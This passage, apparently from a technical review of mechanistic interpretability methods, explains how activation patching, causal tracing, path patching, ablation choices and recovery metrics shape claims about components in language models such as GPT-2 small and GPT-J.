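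The results support the claim that, with this noise on the subject's tokens, restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token in ten layers around layer 17 raises the probability of the right answer by 6.6 points on average. Meng and colleagues go beyond this effect to a conclusion about storage. They hold that middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject and output its remembered properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

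Tracing does not change weights, so a large restoration effect cannot by itself establish a mechanism claim about which weights store a fact. For example, restoring the subject's token vectors before the first layer undoes the corruption and brings the answer back completely, but this does not show that the input vector for "Needle" contains the building's location. A restored activation may contain the fact, or it may only identify the subject well enough for later layers to look the fact up. The test with frozen MLPs is better evidence because it shows that the early activations depend on later MLPs for their effect, but it does not show which weights encode that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

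### Noise and other corruptions

Causal tracing starts from an input that lacks the information about the subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to produce such an input, noise and token replacement, which replaces "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but with token replacement the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

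The window also contributes to the peak. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise corruption, joint restoration gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. The layers may work together, or joint restoration may keep corrupted information out of the whole window. In either case, the window's effect cannot be divided among its layers.

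Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more to the network than hide the subject. They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by corrupting the second mention of the repeated name. After token replacement, the Name Mover Heads attended mainly to one name, as they do in ordinary runs, but with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the Name Mover Heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

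A simpler reason to expect different results is that the two methods may remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so the network still has that information after the swap, and restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise may also hide the fact that the subject is a landmark, which leaves more to restore. On this reading, both traces can be correct. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where suitable pairs exist, but they do not say that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, they found sharper peaks with token replacement than with noise.

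Results depend even on which token is replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three Name Mover Heads when they corrupted the repeated name's second mention, but found all three with almost every variant of the method when they corrupted the other two name tokens. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising gave attention-head rankings with a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted IOI sentence swapped the names, but only 0.51 when it used three unrelated names.

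Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a third corruption, replacing the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant. Their traces were more sharply localised. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 43% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20% when they used noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The small positive effects that noise gives for most components may therefore be due more to the corruption than to the components.

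### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues did not rely on tracing alone. They also developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the key $k_*$ that the subject produces, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and updates the matrix:

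$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the vector $\Lambda$ is set so that $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$. The edit disturbs the other stored values as little as possible. On one standard test, models edited with ROME gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

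Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best where its tracing effect is largest, as it should if tracing shows where the fact is stored. They edited each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, at nine layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

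The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing identified layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9), but editing within that range worked.

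The rewrite scores may have left almost nothing for the tracing effect to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance that the layer explains must come from the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other measures of success, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2%. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the task most similar to tracing itself.

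Hase and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not refute the effect claims from causal tracing, and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a forward pass, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer, possibly by overriding information from other layers. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, that would help explain why edits succeed at many layers, but it would also make a successful edit poor evidence that the original fact was in the edited layer.

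Researchers continued to use tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of how editing damages a model's other knowledge, traced facts in a two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) took a safer approach and directly measured the success of ROME edits at each layer, in a language model with a different architecture. As recently as 2026, researchers applied causal tracing to masked diffusion language models. Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short English statements, so their near-zero correlations may not hold for newer models, but in any model, researchers have to try an edit to know where it works.

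### Faithfulness scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the values used to replace the activations of all components outside the circuit at once. Wang and colleagues measured 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads at the token positions where the circuit does not use them.

Miller and colleagues recalculated the score for the same circuit with other reasonable settings. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every token position lowered the scores further, while ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised them substantially. When they ablated individual connections at specific positions, the setting that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full network does. Some other settings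 gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues note that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

Two ablations can give different circuits even when the model's algorithm is known in advance, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one is worse at finding a single true circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this on models made with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of these programs computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In the resulting model, an attention head receives a connection from the input but uses only the token positions it carries. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the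 information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

Both circuits are correct, but they support different effect claims. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing three automatic search methods that rely on resampling, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation determines whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to those who take this for granted.

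Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation here too. They searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections and measured how far each circuit's output was from the full network's. With optimal ablation the distance was 32% smaller than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation and 88% smaller than with resampling. They also found that the hand-built IOI circuit was nearly as good as the best circuit of its size under optimal ablation, whereas under the other methods a search could find smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less error. They count this in favour of their method because researchers who studied the network closely had probably found the important components. This assumes the hand-built circuit is about right, and Wang and colleagues' own tests had revealed gaps in it. The improvement may also come from the fitted constants rather than the choice of circuit, because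 a search that adjusts the constants together with the connections can choose values that help the remaining components do the task.

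## What the rest of the network does during the intervention

The effect of overwriting an activation depends on what the other components compute in the same run. Suppose a network has $h_1 = 3x$, $h_2 = x$ and $y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2)$, with $x = 1$ as the clean input and $x = 0$ as the corrupted one. Copying the corrupted value of $h_2$ into the clean run raises the output from 2 to 3. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0. Both experiments swap the same two values of $h_2$, but $h_1$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. A claim about the effect of $h_2$ therefore has to specify the state of the rest of the network. In deeper networks, it also has to specify which later components may respond to the change.

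### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three effects of changing a component's activation. For the total effect, they overwrite the activation and recompute everything downstream, as in ordinary patching. For the direct effect, they also hold every other activation at its value from the unaltered run, so the change reaches the output only directly, through the residual stream. For the indirect effect, they keep the component at its original value and set the activations between it and the output to the values they take when the component is changed.

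Let $Z$ be the component, $z'$ its new value and $R$ all the other activations. On input $x$, the first two effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x,\ Z \leftarrow z') - Y(x), \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y(x,\ Z \leftarrow z',\ R \leftarrow R(x)) - Y(x)$$

Direct effects on the logits are easy to compute in a transformer because the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, except for a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a variant) that first rescales the stream to a standard size. If the researcher fixes the scale at its original value, each component contributes separately to each logit. Only activations at the final token can have a direct effect, because information from earlier tokens can only get there through an attention head.

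The term "indirect effect" has a second meaning in this literature. In causal tracing, the input is the cause and the component is the intermediate variable, so a head's indirect effect is the part of the input's effect that passes through the head. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause. Other researchers use "indirect effect through a head" for the quantity that McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of overwriting that head with its corrupted value, apart from the sign.

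### Choosing the routes with path patching

Path patching lets a researcher choose which routes carry a change. To test whether a head affects the output through certain later components, the receivers, Wang and colleagues use four forward passes:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on a new sentence and save the output of the head under study.
3. Run it on the original sentence with the head set to its new output and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the values that the receivers would now take.
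4. Run it on the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receivers with the recorded values, and let everything after them respond.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs in step 3, so they count a path through an MLP as direct, whereas McGrath and colleagues freeze the MLPs too. The same head can have a different direct effect under each method, so a claim about its direct effect must specify which components count as intermediaries.

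*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. The formalism gives such claims exact truth conditions. For example, "this head influences the output only through those three heads" is true if patching all the head's other routes leaves the output unchanged.

### Noising, denoising and the interaction term

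Patching a component between a clean input $a$ and a corrupted input $a'$ involves four possible runs. Let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be the component's activations on the two inputs. $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the outputs without intervention, $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output of the corrupted run with the clean activation restored, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output of the clean run with the corrupted activation inserted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that denoising and noising measure different quantities. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

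$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect, which is the PIE plus an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

For $h_2$ in the small network, the PIE is 0, the NIE is −1 and the interaction is −1.

These names differ from Pearl's. In 2001 Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity with the rest of the system in the baseline state, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. They follow a later convention from epidemiology because most interpretability researchers use noising. A reader who sees "natural indirect effect" in a paper therefore has to check which run supplied the background.

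The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs has three parts. The PIE is the part that the component's clean value produces alone. The pure direct effect, $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is the part that everything else produces without the component's clean value. The interaction is the remainder, which depends on both together. The PIE depends on context because it is the component's effect when the rest of the network is in the corrupted state, while the NIE is its effect when the rest is in the clean state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' description of the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component leaves out this dependence.

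In a transformer, information can bypass any component. For example, the model adds a head's output to the residual stream from earlier layers and to the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Those other terms reach later layers without passing through the head. When a researcher patches the head, the other terms still carry information from the original run, and later layers combine it nonlinearly with the patched output.

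Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\bar{H}$ the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output as a function of the residual stream, taken over the region between the four runs. Then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

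The interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected, or if the effects of the two changes on the output add up, as they do when the later computation is linear in that region. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted sentences differ very little. In 99 of 129 models compiled with Tracr, it was practically zero for every component and input pair. We may therefore learn little from tests on compiled models about how patching methods perform on trained networks, where interactions can be large.

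### Sufficiency and necessity

Logic gates show the difference between the two directions in its simplest form. Suppose a component $C$ reads two components, $A$ and $B$, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. A researcher patches $A$ alone and measures $C$:

| How $C$ combines $A$ and $B$ | Clean run | Corrupted run | $A$ restored in the corrupted run | $A$ corrupted in the clean run | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
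|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use their gate examples to distinguish sufficiency claims from necessity claims. Denoising tests the sufficiency claim that restoring a component's clean activation is enough to bring the behaviour back in the corrupted run. Noising tests the necessity claim that the clean run loses the behaviour without the component's clean activation. Neither claim implies the other. In the OR gate, $A$ is sufficient but not necessary, because $B$ can also turn $C$ on. In the AND gate, $A$ is necessary but not sufficient, because $C$ also needs $B$.

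Both claims depend on what the corruption changes. If the corrupted run of the AND gate had turned off $A$ but left $B$ at 1, restoring $A$ would have been sufficient. Sufficiency is also easy to achieve late in the network, because a late activation from the clean run already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head or either word's vector alone does not, so a researcher who relied on denoising would find only the last step. Noising the neuron, the head or either word's vector removes the answer.

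Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use noising and denoising together to classify a circuit's connections. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to a sum if both find it. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often linked routes for different functions that the task needs. The two searches must be equally sensitive, because if one is too strict to find a connection in a sum, that connection looks like part of a gate. They also point out that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore tends to discard backups.

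### The IOI circuit, head by head

Trained models contain both patterns, and the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small has examples of each. Wang and colleagues traced this circuit backwards from the logits with path patching. In the prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the computation begins at the second "Kristi". Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "Kristi". Induction Heads attend to the token after the first "Kristi", where Previous Token Heads have written information about the name before it. The outputs of the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads indicate that the name has occurred before, and where.

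At the final token, four S-Inhibition Heads read this signal and shift the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "Kristi", so that the Name Mover Heads copy "Juana" to the output. To find out what the signal contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The repeated name's position mattered more than its identity. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while replacing only the identity information with that of a random name lowered it to 2.45.

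On this account, the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The results for five heads, in units of logit difference, were:

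| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

The Name Mover Heads resemble inputs to an OR gate. Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run strongly promotes the right name, but corrupting it in a clean run does little harm. For head 9.6, even the sign of the effect changes, as the model does better on average when this head is corrupted in a clean run.

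Heads 5.5 and 8.6 resemble inputs to an AND gate. They help the Name Mover Heads find the right name, but restoring them in the corrupted run gives the Name Mover Heads nothing useful to copy, because the corrupted sentence doesn't contain "Juana". Removing them from the clean run makes the Name Mover Heads attend to the wrong name more often.

A researcher who ranks heads by one measure will therefore miss heads that rank high by the other. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads under noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, did so under denoising, in 19th place. Other heads ranked higher under denoising. Head 9.9 was first under denoising and twelfth under noising, and the four backup heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

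The disagreement between the rankings depends on the task and the model. On subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted sentence differs only in whether one word is singular or plural, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between the two measures (1 would mean the same order). On IOI with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. Some of the disagreement may be about heads with almost no effect, whose order means little, but the table shows that the rankings also differ on the heads that matter most for the explanation.

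### Ablating all heads and ablating the circuit

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the corrupted sentence, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

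Only attention heads can carry information from the names to the final token, and the two sentences in a pair end with the same word in the same position. Corrupting every head at every position therefore gives exactly the output of the corrupted run, in which the model receives no information about the original names and is unlikely to favour either strongly. Corrupting only the circuit leaves 118 other heads that still respond to the original names, and together they favour the wrong one.

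Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. These heads therefore help the model in the first case and harm it in the second. Both effect claims are true, but "the heads outside the circuit help the model" has no truth value until someone specifies the state of the circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

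GPT-2 small still works when its three Name Mover Heads are knocked out, because other heads take over. Wang and colleagues identified these heads by repeating the path patching after the knockout. They selected eight, each now with a direct effect on the logits of more than 2%, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four behave much like Name Mover Heads, while the rest are more varied, including one that mainly copies the wrong name. The knockout also reversed the effect of head 10.7, which normally lowers the right name's logit but now raised it.

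Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements support the label "backup" for only some of these heads. When they ablated the Name Mover Heads, the noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads, had about the same effect as before. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured direct effects after mean ablation, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects with activations from a paired sentence. Still, a negative interaction term alone is not enough to show that a head is a backup.

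Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the direct effects of later layers before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect.

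Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on general text, in models from several families. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that does not appear as a lower logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but its size varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

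Some of this compensation comes from the normalisation step rather than from another component taking over. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. They also found that the Backup Name Mover Heads sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation, so these heads do not act only as backups, even if they appear to on IOI sentences.

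### Overdetermination and chains of causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard example from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks each time. This is called overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR gate in its clean run.

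In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Researchers can find preempted components by ablating the ones they already know and repeating the search, but with overdetermination they may have no known component to start from.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar effects usually add to one another, so ablating one alone still has some effect. Partial redundancy can still make single ablations misleading. On a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the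 sum of 0.89. To catch redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating components where they are active and also injecting high activations where they are inactive. This extends the combination of noising and denoising to cases without matched sentences.

Two true claims about neighbouring links in a circuit do not establish a claim about the whole chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so survival does not depend on it. Similarly, one component can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has no overall effect on the output. Inferring a claim about the chain from claims about its links is safe if every route from the first component to the output passes through the second,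 and if the first can give the second any value that the second can take. The bypasses in a transformer make these conditions unlikely to hold for individual heads and neurons.

Researchers who keep only components that affect the final output can also miss how an intermediate step arises. Mueller examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it did not show what activated that feature. Measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, Mueller found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The original search had left these out, even though they did affect the layer 3 feature.

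### When a backup takes over

Suppose somebody says of a Name Mover Head "this head matters", and a critic replies that the model does just as well without it. The sentence is incomplete, and its different completions have different truth values. For head 9.6 on IOI:

- "Corrupting its output in the clean run, with all later components free to respond, lowers the logit difference" is false, since the logit difference rises by 0.47.
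- "Restoring its output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference" is true, and the rise is 1.09.
- "Its direct contribution to the logits supports the right name in ordinary runs" is true according to Wang and colleagues' path patching.

The claim that the model needs the three Name Mover Heads to perform the task is false, because knocking out all three reduces its performance so little.

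Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if the model compensated perfectly for losing it. No single number is the true effect. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the total effect, because the backups will also respond in practice. For a claim about mechanism, the head's contribution in the intact run is more relevant. A backup's response shows what the network can do after the head is ablated, but not that the head was idle before.

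McGrath and colleagues frame the same question as one of responsibility, and suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causality may help to answer it. Roughly, this theory counts something as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while certain other variables keep their actual values. In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The corresponding experiment on a network is to ablate the Name Mover Heads while freezing the backup heads at their outputs from the clean run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the Name Mover Heads helped to produce the answer in that run, even though the model could have produced it without them.

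## Which outcomes are measured and which cases are averaged

Most published claims about components are general. For example, "These heads support indirect object identification" is about a whole task, so no single patched run can settle it. To give the claim a truth value, a researcher must choose an outcome measure, a population of inputs, a population of interventions, and a rule for combining the cases. The rule can be a quantifier, such as "on every prompt" or "on most prompts", or a threshold for an average. A complete version might read: "Over sentences drawn from these templates, copying these heads' clean outputs into the corrupted run recovers at least 90% of the logit difference on average."

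### Four ways to score the same patch

Researchers usually score a patch by the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, accuracy, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the clean run with the distribution $Q$ of the patched run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

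Suppose a network has only three possible next words: "Juana" (the right answer), "Kristi" and "the". Patch A lowers the logits of both names by 2. Patch B raises the logit of "Kristi" by 2.

| Run | Logits of "Juana", "Kristi", "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Juana" | KL divergence from clean run | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 0, 2 | 3 | 71% | 0 | "Juana" |
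| Patch A | 1, −2, 2 | 3 | 27% | 0.46 | "the" |
| Patch B | 3, 2, 2 | 1 | 58% | 0.13 | "Juana" |

Patch A leaves the logit difference unchanged, while patch B reduces it by two thirds. Yet patch A does far more damage than patch B when the outcome is probability or KL divergence. Accuracy after patch A depends on the scoring rule. The network no longer outputs "Juana" but still ranks it above "Kristi", so its answer counts as wrong if it must output the correct name and as right if only the two names are compared.

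All these numbers are correct. Patch A disrupts the network's tendency to continue with a name, and patch B disrupts its choice between the two names. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for IOI because it is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Mueller and colleagues also use it in their MIB benchmark, but note that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure partly defines the task.

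Measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name in IOI sentences, the original answer's probability in the corrupted run was only 3% on average, so patching could lower it by at most 3 points on average. Patching head 11.10, which normally reduces the preference for the right answer, lowered the probability by 2.2 points, too little to meet their cutoff for an important head. They did detect the head using the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

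The measure also affects where a fact seems to be processed. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. With noise corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, so the claim that the last token matters more is true for probability but false for logit difference.

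### Normalised recovery and clipping

To compare prompts, researchers often express a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With $g$ as the behaviour score, for instance the logit difference, Asiaee defines recovery as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. Clipping replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

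Clipping hides harm and overshooting. Restoring head 10.7 in a corrupted IOI run lowers the logit difference by 1.61 on average. Clipped recovery is 0 on every sentence where restoring the head lowers the logit difference, the same as for a head that does nothing. Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may come from unnatural interventions, but head 10.7 also has a negative effect in the clean run, so clipping would remove a real finding.

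Without clipping, a small denominator can dominate the average. Suppose the clean and corrupted scores are 10 apart for one sentence pair, and the patch raises the score by 9. For a second pair, they are 0.1 apart and the patch lowers the score by 0.9. The recoveries are 0.9 and −9, which average −4.05. Clipping them first gives an average of 0.45, and dividing the total change by the total gap gives 0.80. A claim of "at least 75% recovery" is true only on the last calculation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the worst scores on individual samples in real circuits tended to occur where the full model's own behaviour was weak. They attribute these scores to the ratio rather than to defects in the circuits.

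Values above 1 raise a question about what a good circuit is. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can outperform the full network. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use "faithfulness" both for good performance and for closeness to the full model, and they split it into two scores. With $f(C_k)$ as the unclipped faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the network's connections, the scores are

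$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Overshooting improves the first score, where higher is better, but worsens the second, where 0 is best. Both scores cover a range of circuit sizes, so comparisons of discovery methods do not depend on one arbitrary size.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a head always favours the name that comes first in the sentence. It raises the logit difference by 2 when the right name comes first and lowers it by 2 when the right name comes second. If both orders are equally common, the head's average effect is 0, but the claim that the head has no effect is false, because it changes the output on every prompt.

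Averaging the sizes of the effects gives 2 instead of 0. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, $|\mathbb{E}[I]|$, but estimates it with an average of absolute values, $\mathbb{E}[|\hat I|]$, so that opposite effects do not cancel. The average of absolute values is better for finding components like the head above, but it does not show whether a component helps or harms, and it is positive even if the effects are only small random fluctuations.

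Averaging can also merge different mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits on arithmetic and on a task that asks which object is in which box. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. When they mixed the two datasets, the search returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. A high score over a population therefore doesn't show that the network handles every case in it the same way.

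Whether a claim about "the IOI task" is true can depend on which sentences the researcher counts as IOI. Rai and colleagues built variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two people or three, and tested whether the circuit for one variant was faithful on another. In only 43 of 136 pairs was each variant's circuit faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits was.

### The score as an expectation

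Asiaee proposes to write every reported score as an estimand, the exact quantity that the measurement is meant to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a single trial. The claim "the average is above 0.9" means $\theta > 0.9$, which is true or false even if no one has run enough trials to find out.

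Asiaee applied this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, comparing it with compressed versions that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each trial uses two images. With probability $p$, each retained unit takes the value it has on the second image, in the original and the compressed network alike. The score is the share of trials in which both networks then predict the same digit (their interchange intervention accuracy). With 256 units kept, the results were:

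| How the network was compressed | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
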